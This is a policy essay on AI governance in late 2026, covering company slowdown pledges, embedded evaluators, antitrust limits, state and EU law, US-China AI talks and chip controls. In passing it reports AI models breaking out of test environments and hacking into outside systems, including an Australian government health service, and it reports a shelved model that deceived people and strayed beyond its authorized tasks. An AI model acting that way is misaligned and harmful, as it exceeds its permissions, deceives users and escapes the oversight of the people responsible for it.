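On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from Anthropic, after three years of doing research there and at OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by putting competition ahead of safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. That summer, models from both companies had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems.

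Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

Four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic had always tried to build AI carefully while competing commercially, but he now thought safety spending was not enough unless capabilities also advanced more slowly. He committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators immediately, but said shared limits on speed would need other companies and probably governments.

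OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised to let evaluators in too. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, also backed a slower pace. Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed President Trump's opposition among the main obstacles to a slowdown, along with the profit motive and competition at home and abroad. His administration did not want to lose the American lead over China. Later that month he vowed not to "stifle" a technology he expects to matter more than the Industrial Revolution.

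Others suspected a commercial motive. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was arguing for stopping open-source AI and concentrating enormous power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubted that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

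Amodei had already faced a similar charge in August, when Trump's AI adviser David Sacks accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the leading AI companies, including itself.

Which companies each proposal would hurt matters more than his motives. Anthropic would mostly hurt itself by delaying its own model, but a speed limit on every company could preserve its lead. Rivals therefore have good reason to ask who would set the limit and whether it would also bind smaller competitors. These concerns don't make the danger less real, and Coxon, who had no company to protect, had given much the same warning.

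### What the companies did

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading, because on the same day Trump ordered the federal government to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

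Trump called the accord "morally binding". Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start". The timing was awkward for supporters of self-regulation because, as Basu notes, the *New York Times* reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

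OpenAI did hold back a model. In August it said it would slow development of Astra because of cybersecurity concerns. On 28 September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* reported that the company had abandoned the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model deceived people more often and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its customers waited only about a month longer for a new model.

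Anthropic also continued to introduce new models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. By Anthropic's own figures, Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of a set of real freelance projects at least as well as a professional, compared with about 21% for its earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

Three weeks later Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety work. Anthropic also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). It will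 extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

These are real sacrifices for a company in a race, and OpenAI's decision shows that bad test results can stop a release. The November models did not break the promises, because Amodei had warned that progress would still seem fast. But the promises limit very little. At the doubled pace METR estimated, Anthropic could stop all capabilities work for six weeks, which it did not do, and still make about 1.8 times the historical amount of progress in a year.

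Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic went public in November, and its shares briefly fell below their initial price of $83 that month. The Straits Times saw the company's 14-day wait, which is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends, as a sign of this pressure. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning the essay came out, so investors did not obviously punish the delay, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. Altman said OpenAI would postpone its own share sale until it could make safety decisions with confidence.

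### What outside evaluators can do

Amodei considers embedded evaluators the most important step for making promises checkable. Outsiders cannot normally tell, for example, whether Anthropic keeps to its 14-day wait, but an evaluator with a badge, a company laptop and access to the training systems probably could.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what the METR employees publish. That is an improvement on METR's review of the August risk report, which Anthropic had the right to block. Other evaluators at Anthropic get less access and less freedom to publish.

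OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, its account of the arrangement, says the groups publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope. OpenAI can also redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. A delay of a few weeks could matter a great deal if evaluators found a problem just before a release.

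If bank examiners find an unsafe practice, regulators can order the bank to stop it, whereas METR can only report what it has seen. Even legal power may not be enough. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses but had not acted forcefully enough. Evaluators without legal power depend on an AI company's managers, its board or the public to act on a warning. The companies also let them in voluntarily, so a company under enough pressure could send them away.

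### Whether companies may agree to slow down

Companies that wanted to slow down together would run into antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay better products looks much like one. In 1969 the US government sued the large car manufacturers for agreeing to hold back equipment that reduced pollution.

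A concern for safety is not a reliable defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected such a defence from engineers, who had argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The law does not let competitors justify an agreement by saying that competition itself is harmful, and AI companies would have to make much the same argument to defend an agreement on safety.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries that fear of an antitrust investigation could deter even useful cooperation, such as testing models together or sharing information about dangers. Anthropic later raised the possibility of a coordinated pause with verification, but Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent that too.

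Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both are partly right. Each company may admit evaluators or delay its own model on its own, and companies may jointly ask Congress for a law. But they need legal protection to promise one another that they will limit how fast they develop AI.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

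The case looks weak on the public evidence. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2007, plaintiffs have had to present facts that suggest an agreement, and rivals who say similar things in public may have reached the same view separately. The subscribers must also show they were harmed, which is difficult when two of the companies they sued released better models in November. But anyone who wins an antitrust suit can collect three times their losses, so even a weak case may make company lawyers cautious about future safety meetings.

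One remedy would be an exemption from antitrust law. Most of the experts who answered in *AI & Antitrust*, which the US Chamber of Commerce published in November, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could do harm if companies used safety meetings to fix prices or keep out new competitors. But guidance doesn't bind the courts or private plaintiffs, so customers could still sue. Lawfare, a legal publication, has published proposals for safe harbours, which would protect only certain kinds of cooperation.

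Congress could avoid most of the problem by setting the same limit for every company. The companies would then be obeying a law and would not need an agreement.

### Which laws could stop a dangerous model

Most existing rules and commitments require or encourage companies to disclose dangers. Very few would let anyone stop a model.

| | In force in December 2026? | What it could do about a dangerous model |
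|---|---|---|
| **White House Accord** | Signed, but voluntary | Encourage audits |
| **Embedded evaluators** | At Anthropic and OpenAI | Expose the danger |
| **California's SB 53** | Yes | Force the company to disclose risks and incidents |
| **European Union's AI Act** | Yes | Take the model off the European market |
| **Anthropic's leaked bill** | No | Block it, if a court found an imminent catastrophic risk |
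| **Nonprofits' lawsuit** | Undecided | Halt its development, if the court agreed |

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only in-house, which most laws do not cover. But California cannot order a company to withdraw a model, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

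The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer must test such a model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue and require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

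This is the strongest power to stop a model among the laws now in force, but it covers only the European market, so a company could withdraw a dangerous model from Europe and keep selling it elsewhere. The Act also does little about models before they are sold, or about a model that a company in California trains and uses only for its own research, where recursive self-improvement would probably begin. California learns more about these in-house models than the European Union does, but it cannot stop them.

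No US federal law gives the government a comparable power over frontier models. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, recalls that Anthropic supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois because nobody yet knew which risks to legislate against. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to justify mandatory testing and a power to block models, like the Federal Aviation Administration's power to ground unsafe aircraft.

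The bill that Anthropic circulated privately in Congress, which *Politico* published on 16 October, would have made it harder for the government to block a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government would have had to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and evaluators would not have needed a licence. Blocking a model at that point may be too late if it has already copied itself or helped to build a successor. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Neither bill is law yet.

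The leaked bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite this part because its wording was too imprecise. In his November essay, Amodei wanted a federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed, and Mowshowitz agrees. A weak federal law that overrode SB 53 might leave companies with fewer duties than they have now.

Both also want companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every safety rule. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but it works badly for the largest ones. A company worth $2 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay for at most a fifth of it, and human extinction would leave nobody to bring a claim.

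On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to halt frontier AI development, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the threat AI poses to humanity.

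A court order could in principle halt development, which no other measure in the table could do, but the nonprofits face serious difficulties. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must have lost money or property, and most of the harm the nonprofits fear has not happened yet. Judges may also think that such a large decision belongs to legislators, and appeals could take years. Subscribers are suing company leaders for supporting a slowdown, while nonprofits are suing them for continuing development despite their own warnings, so lawyers may well advise the leaders to say less about the danger.

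### Whether voters would support limits

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. The Pew poll in February had found almost the same share. The pollsters may have worded their questions differently, but the similar results suggest that the worry predates Coxon's resignation and might outlast the news coverage.

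Trump therefore opposes a slowdown that many of his own party's voters would probably welcome. That gives Congress some room to act, but voters may not accept the drawbacks. A person can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and still vote on prices or immigration. The AP-NORC question on speed also does not measure how many people would support a binding limit if they thought China would ignore it, or if it meant waiting longer for a new medicine.

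Lawmakers' behaviour is better evidence of political will, and it is mixed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a larger bill, so there was little support for leaving the industry unregulated. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted disclosure laws. But despite voters' concern, neither Congress nor any state has yet given officials the power to stop a frontier model.

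## Bringing in the United States, China and other states

An agreement to stop short of superintelligence could begin with only the United States and China, which can negotiate faster than a group of two hundred governments. The leading developers are all American or Chinese, and about 82% of the computing power supplied since 2022 went to these two countries. If both governments held their companies to a limit, probably nobody else could reach superintelligence soon.

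Inspectors have to follow new chips from the factories, which are mostly in Taiwan and South Korea, so the authorities there would have to let the inspectors in from the start.

### Why the number of members has to grow

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP to train. About 100,000 H100-equivalents could do that in four months, and they would cost $3.1 billion at the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each. The table shows what happens if better methods cut the required compute to a third each year and chip prices stay the same.

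| Years from now | Chips needed | Cost of the chips | Who could afford them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 100,000 | $3.1 billion | Rich states and the largest companies |
| **2** | 11,000 | $350 million | Most medium-sized states |
| **4** | 1,200 | $39 million | Almost any state |
| **6** | 140 | $4 million | Many private companies |

A newcomer needs money, skilled researchers and a supplier willing to sell it chips. A ban on research would also slow the fall in cost.

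Each additional state that could build superintelligence makes the agreement more likely to fail. If each state has a 95% chance of keeping to the limits, there is a 90% chance that two states will both comply, but only a 36% chance that twenty all will. An agreement between the United States and China could therefore work for a few years, and they would have to use those years to bring in other states.

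### What the two governments agreed in September

Official talks on AI between the United States and China have been rare. The two countries met in Geneva in May 2024, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China saw the talks as part of a wider effort to steady the relationship, whereas the United States treated them as a specialized channel for managing risk. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

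The United States and China held no further official dialogue on AI for more than two years after Geneva. Xiao (2026) finds this gap remarkable given the pace of AI development, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would talk about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They signed nothing on guardrails, as Stan (2026) notes in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Officials held a first exchange on AI in September, alongside trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchange as candid and constructive.

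Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government published its own list of results, in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both. The next table compares them and adds what each side reported after the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

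| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the dialogue** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Subject** | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Channel for warning of incidents** | Agreed | Agreed |
| **"Minimum guardrails" (Shenzhen)** | Agreed, according to Trump | Not mentioned |
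| **People in military decisions (Shenzhen)** | Agreed, according to Bessent | Not mentioned |

The American name could easily mislead because Trump calls all AI "super intelligence". The White House said the two sides had agreed to use his term, but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in a speech that the two countries were still setting up the warning channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found on 17 November that neither government had announced a date for the November exchange. Trump and Xi discussed AI two days later, but it is unclear whether their officials held the separate exchange.

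### What "minimum guardrails" means

The leaders met in Shenzhen for about an hour. Trump then told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts his warning that rules could hamper innovation with Xi's call to keep AI under human control. Trump's two positions are compatible only if the guardrails are voluntary or very weak.

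The Chinese account of the meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), does not mention guardrails. It reports that Xi wanted the two countries to communicate more, guard against AI safety risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control. According to the same account, Trump named superintelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for closer cooperation, which sounds more like trade than arms control. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, and AI could become part of it.

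Bessent reported a more definite result the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says the agreement covers "any military decisions" that AI makes, then says it covers only major military operations. Under the second version, a commander could approve an attack and leave a swarm of drones to choose every target.

Either version would go further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. Both governments published that understanding, but the only evidence for the new one so far is an American official's statement. The new understanding would reduce the danger that AI starts a war by mistake, but it would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

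### How a warning channel could help or mislead

The incident channel, which some people have compared to the Cold War "red telephone", is the most practical result so far. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody has said which incidents would justify using it. EconoTimes adds that nobody has publicly said who would staff it or what should happen after a warning. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argues that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

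A warning sent through the channel would help Washington recognise an accident, but the absence of one could make an accident look like an attack. Suppose a Chinese AI system damages American power stations, and Washington at first considers an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. Suppose China would send a warning after 80% of accidents and a false one to cover 20% of deliberate attacks. If a warning arrives, the probability of an accident rises from 50% to 80%. If none arrives, it falls to 20%, because Washington would have expected a warning after an accident.

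Once the channel exists, a government's silence about an accident looks like guilt. That would be dangerous if the Chinese government were silent only because a company had hidden the accident or not yet noticed it. Both governments would need laws that make companies report serious incidents within hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days.

The channel also leaves out every other country. In June an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian government health statistics service that were closed to the public. Australia would not have received a warning through a channel between Washington and Beijing.

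### How far this is from an agreement

Neither country has promised to limit any model it trains. The closest proposal is on the American agenda for the dialogue. Bessent expected officials to discuss checks on advanced systems before release, but EconoTimes found no mention of such checks in China's public summary. Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) instead reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi emphasized joint action against misuse. Both governments could take such action without slowing their race to develop AI.

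The military promise is the only commitment to verify so far, and it would be very hard to check. Satellites can count missile silos, but the wreckage from a strike doesn't show whether a person approved it. The armed forces could keep tamper-proof records of each decision, but they would have to show some of those records to a rival.

The second step in MIRI's proposed sequence includes a secure line between officials, yearly reports and notice of large training runs. Neither government has promised the reports or the notice, and they have not taken the first step, which includes tracking chips.

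None of this carries a penalty. Either country could suspend trade benefits if the other behaved recklessly, but the current benefits are small compared with spending on AI. The planned tariff cuts apply to about $30 billion of goods on each side. If they averaged ten percentage points, they would save each country's importers about $3 billion a year, roughly the price of the 100,000 chips in the earlier example.

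China would also have to consider whether an American promise would outlast Trump, whose term ends in January 2029. A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, and a later president could easily drop a less formal agreement.

The US and Chinese governments may be closest to agreement on the danger itself, but they started far apart. In September Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China win the AI race. Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. ChinaTechNews reports that the language has since softened, and that China in particular seems keen to cooperate.

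Xi's repeated calls for human control are encouraging because, in the model of Roussel and colleagues, the country that is behind has to fear catastrophe more than the country that is ahead before it will pause. But a country that is behind would also benefit if its rival slowed down, so Xi might say the same even if he were not worried. Inviting foreign inspectors to visit one large Chinese data centre would be much stronger evidence of concern.

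Trump's view is clearer. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes him telling reporters that "Whoever wins with AI wins". Kreps says in the same article that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because they value AI for competition.

The talks have therefore produced no limits, but there is a case for taking them seriously as a first step. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) found no major breakthrough in September, but it quotes Wang Zichen of a Beijing think tank, who sees the working groups and military crisis talks as an effort to make stability last. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests in EconoTimes that the two sides could begin by exchanging technical information that isn't sensitive. This would be useful preparation, but at the present pace it could take longer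 than the shortest forecasts for advanced AI allow.

### The argument over chip controls

While the two governments talk, each has been tightening control of its own technology. American export controls limit which chips China can buy. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced available to China under licence. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new restrictions also cover data centres in other countries, where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

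Supporters of the chip controls want to preserve the American lead and keep the most dangerous projects in fewer hands. They can also argue that, because China wants advanced chips, the United States could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections.

Opponents reply that chip controls make the race harder to end. A government refused chips has reason to think its rival wants to hold it back permanently, and reason to build a chip industry that its rival can't cut off. Some evidence supports them. Bessent himself reports few Chinese orders for H200s, which he attributes to China's efforts to build its own chips.

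He also thinks China is probably many years behind. If so, the controls will protect the lead for some time. But if China is already turning down chips it is allowed to buy, an offer of more chips may not win many concessions. Such an offer will win fewer each year as Chinese factories improve, so the controls are most useful in negotiations now.

Export controls on chips have mixed effects on the prospects for a future agreement. By widening the US lead, they make China harder to bring into a pause, and they encourage smuggling, which leaves some chips unregistered. But with fewer chips, China would need longer for a breakout from the agreement, so giving up the controls for too little in return would be dangerous.

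Rented computing power might be better to trade than chips. The owner of a data centre outside China can measure how much a customer uses and cut it off at once if the customer breaks the rules, while a chip delivered to China stays there. The November restrictions close off this access. That makes sense without an agreement, because a data centre's owner may not know what a customer is training or whether the customer works for the Chinese armed forces. Under an agreement with inspections, access could be a reward for compliance.

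China's export controls could make cooperation harder or easier. On 16 October China proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The rules would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreign access through websites or apps. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

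Washington could see this as China guarding its secrets for an AI race. But the rules could also let Beijing stop a company from publishing the weights of a dangerous model, a release that limits on training could not undo. Whether the rules would work this way depends on how strictly officials apply them, because the draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports.

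Brookings lists chip controls and open-source models among the questions that the dialogue still has to settle. If the two governments exclude chip controls from the dialogue, Washington cannot use them to bargain. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which suggests that a bargain over chips is unlikely soon. Trump and Xi's next chance to discuss one is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

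### What middle powers could do

Middle powers, such as Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, have considerable influence but cannot match the United States or China. A catastrophe would harm them too, yet they are not part of the US-China dialogue. Some campaigners want them to form a coalition, agree not to build superintelligence themselves, and press the United States and China to make the same commitment.

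Such a coalition could have leverage over hardware. If the Netherlands stopped supplying ASML's machines, or Taiwan stopped supplying TSMC's chips, no other company could soon replace them. In 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China, which shows that a few supplier countries can act together.

But they did so under pressure from Washington, and would find it much harder to defy it. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on American protection, and ASML's machines contain American parts. An embargo would also leave both leaders with the chips they already have.

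As a condition of sale, suppliers could require every buyer, American or Chinese, to register its chips and report where they are. This would be less demanding for the suppliers than an embargo. It would not limit AI, but the United States and China would have a register to use if they later agreed on limits. It would work only if all the important suppliers took part, since buyers would otherwise turn to one that set no conditions.

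Middle powers could also do jobs that neither the United States nor China would trust the other to do, such as providing inspectors or hosting the neutral data centres that some verification plans need. Britain already talks to China separately. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records a meeting in Beijing chaired on the Chinese side by the head of the ministry's arms control department. This suggests that China sees AI at least partly as a security problem, though one official's job is weak evidence.

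Not every middle power would welcome strict limits. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that Beijing is courting other countries with open-source AI. A government that can run a good Chinese model on its own computers would lose access to new ones if an agreement stopped companies from publishing them. It would probably want guaranteed access to permitted AI in exchange.

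### What the United Nations can add

Almost every country belongs to the United Nations, so it is the obvious place to widen an agreement. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, briefed the Security Council on the risks of AI. The council can impose sanctions that bind all members. Because the United States and China can each veto sanctions, the council could help enforce a limit on other countries but not on the two that matter most.

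The General Assembly has no such power. In August 2025 it created a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI, both confined to non-military uses. The panel could help governments form a shared view of the danger, because smaller countries may trust it more than they trust American companies. It has no authority to inspect data centres, and the United States objected when the Assembly appointed its members in February 2026.

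UN talks on autonomous weapons show how slowly a large group of governments moves. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for these weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to write the rules, and governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

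Those talks do offer a good way to test what Bessent reported from Shenzhen. If Trump and Xi agreed that people must take part in military decisions, their diplomats could propose that requirement in Geneva. Other governments could then see what the promise covers, and Russia would have to accept or reject it openly.

### States that stay outside

A state that refuses to join becomes more dangerous as others hold back, because it has fewer competitors. Some states would stay out because they wanted superintelligence. Others would accept the limits but wait for a better offer, or would enjoy the safety that members provided without joining.

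Members can make staying out less attractive by selling chips only to each other, as the Montreal Protocol's members did with CFCs. This would work well against a state with no chip industry for as long as training needs thousands of chips, but badly against a state that could run a stolen or published model on hardware it already had.

Russia would be a particularly difficult hold-out. It is far behind in AI, so leaving it out at first would do little harm, but members could hardly threaten a nuclear power with force if it later started a secret project. Trump and Xi met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, in what NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026) calls the first summit of the three countries. They could use the same format to bring Russia in before cheaper training made it a serious competitor.

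The rules for when an agreement takes effect also matter. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 is still not in force because 44 named countries all have to ratify it, which gives each of them a veto. An AI agreement could instead take effect as soon as the United States and China had joined, with a clause that let either leave if another country came close to superintelligence. That would protect them from a country that refused to join, but a false alarm about a third country could end the pause.

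Incentives for reluctant states give every country a reason to wait if the last to join gets the best terms. Members could offer the most computing power and the widest access to permitted AI to countries that join in the first year, and reduce the offer every year after that.
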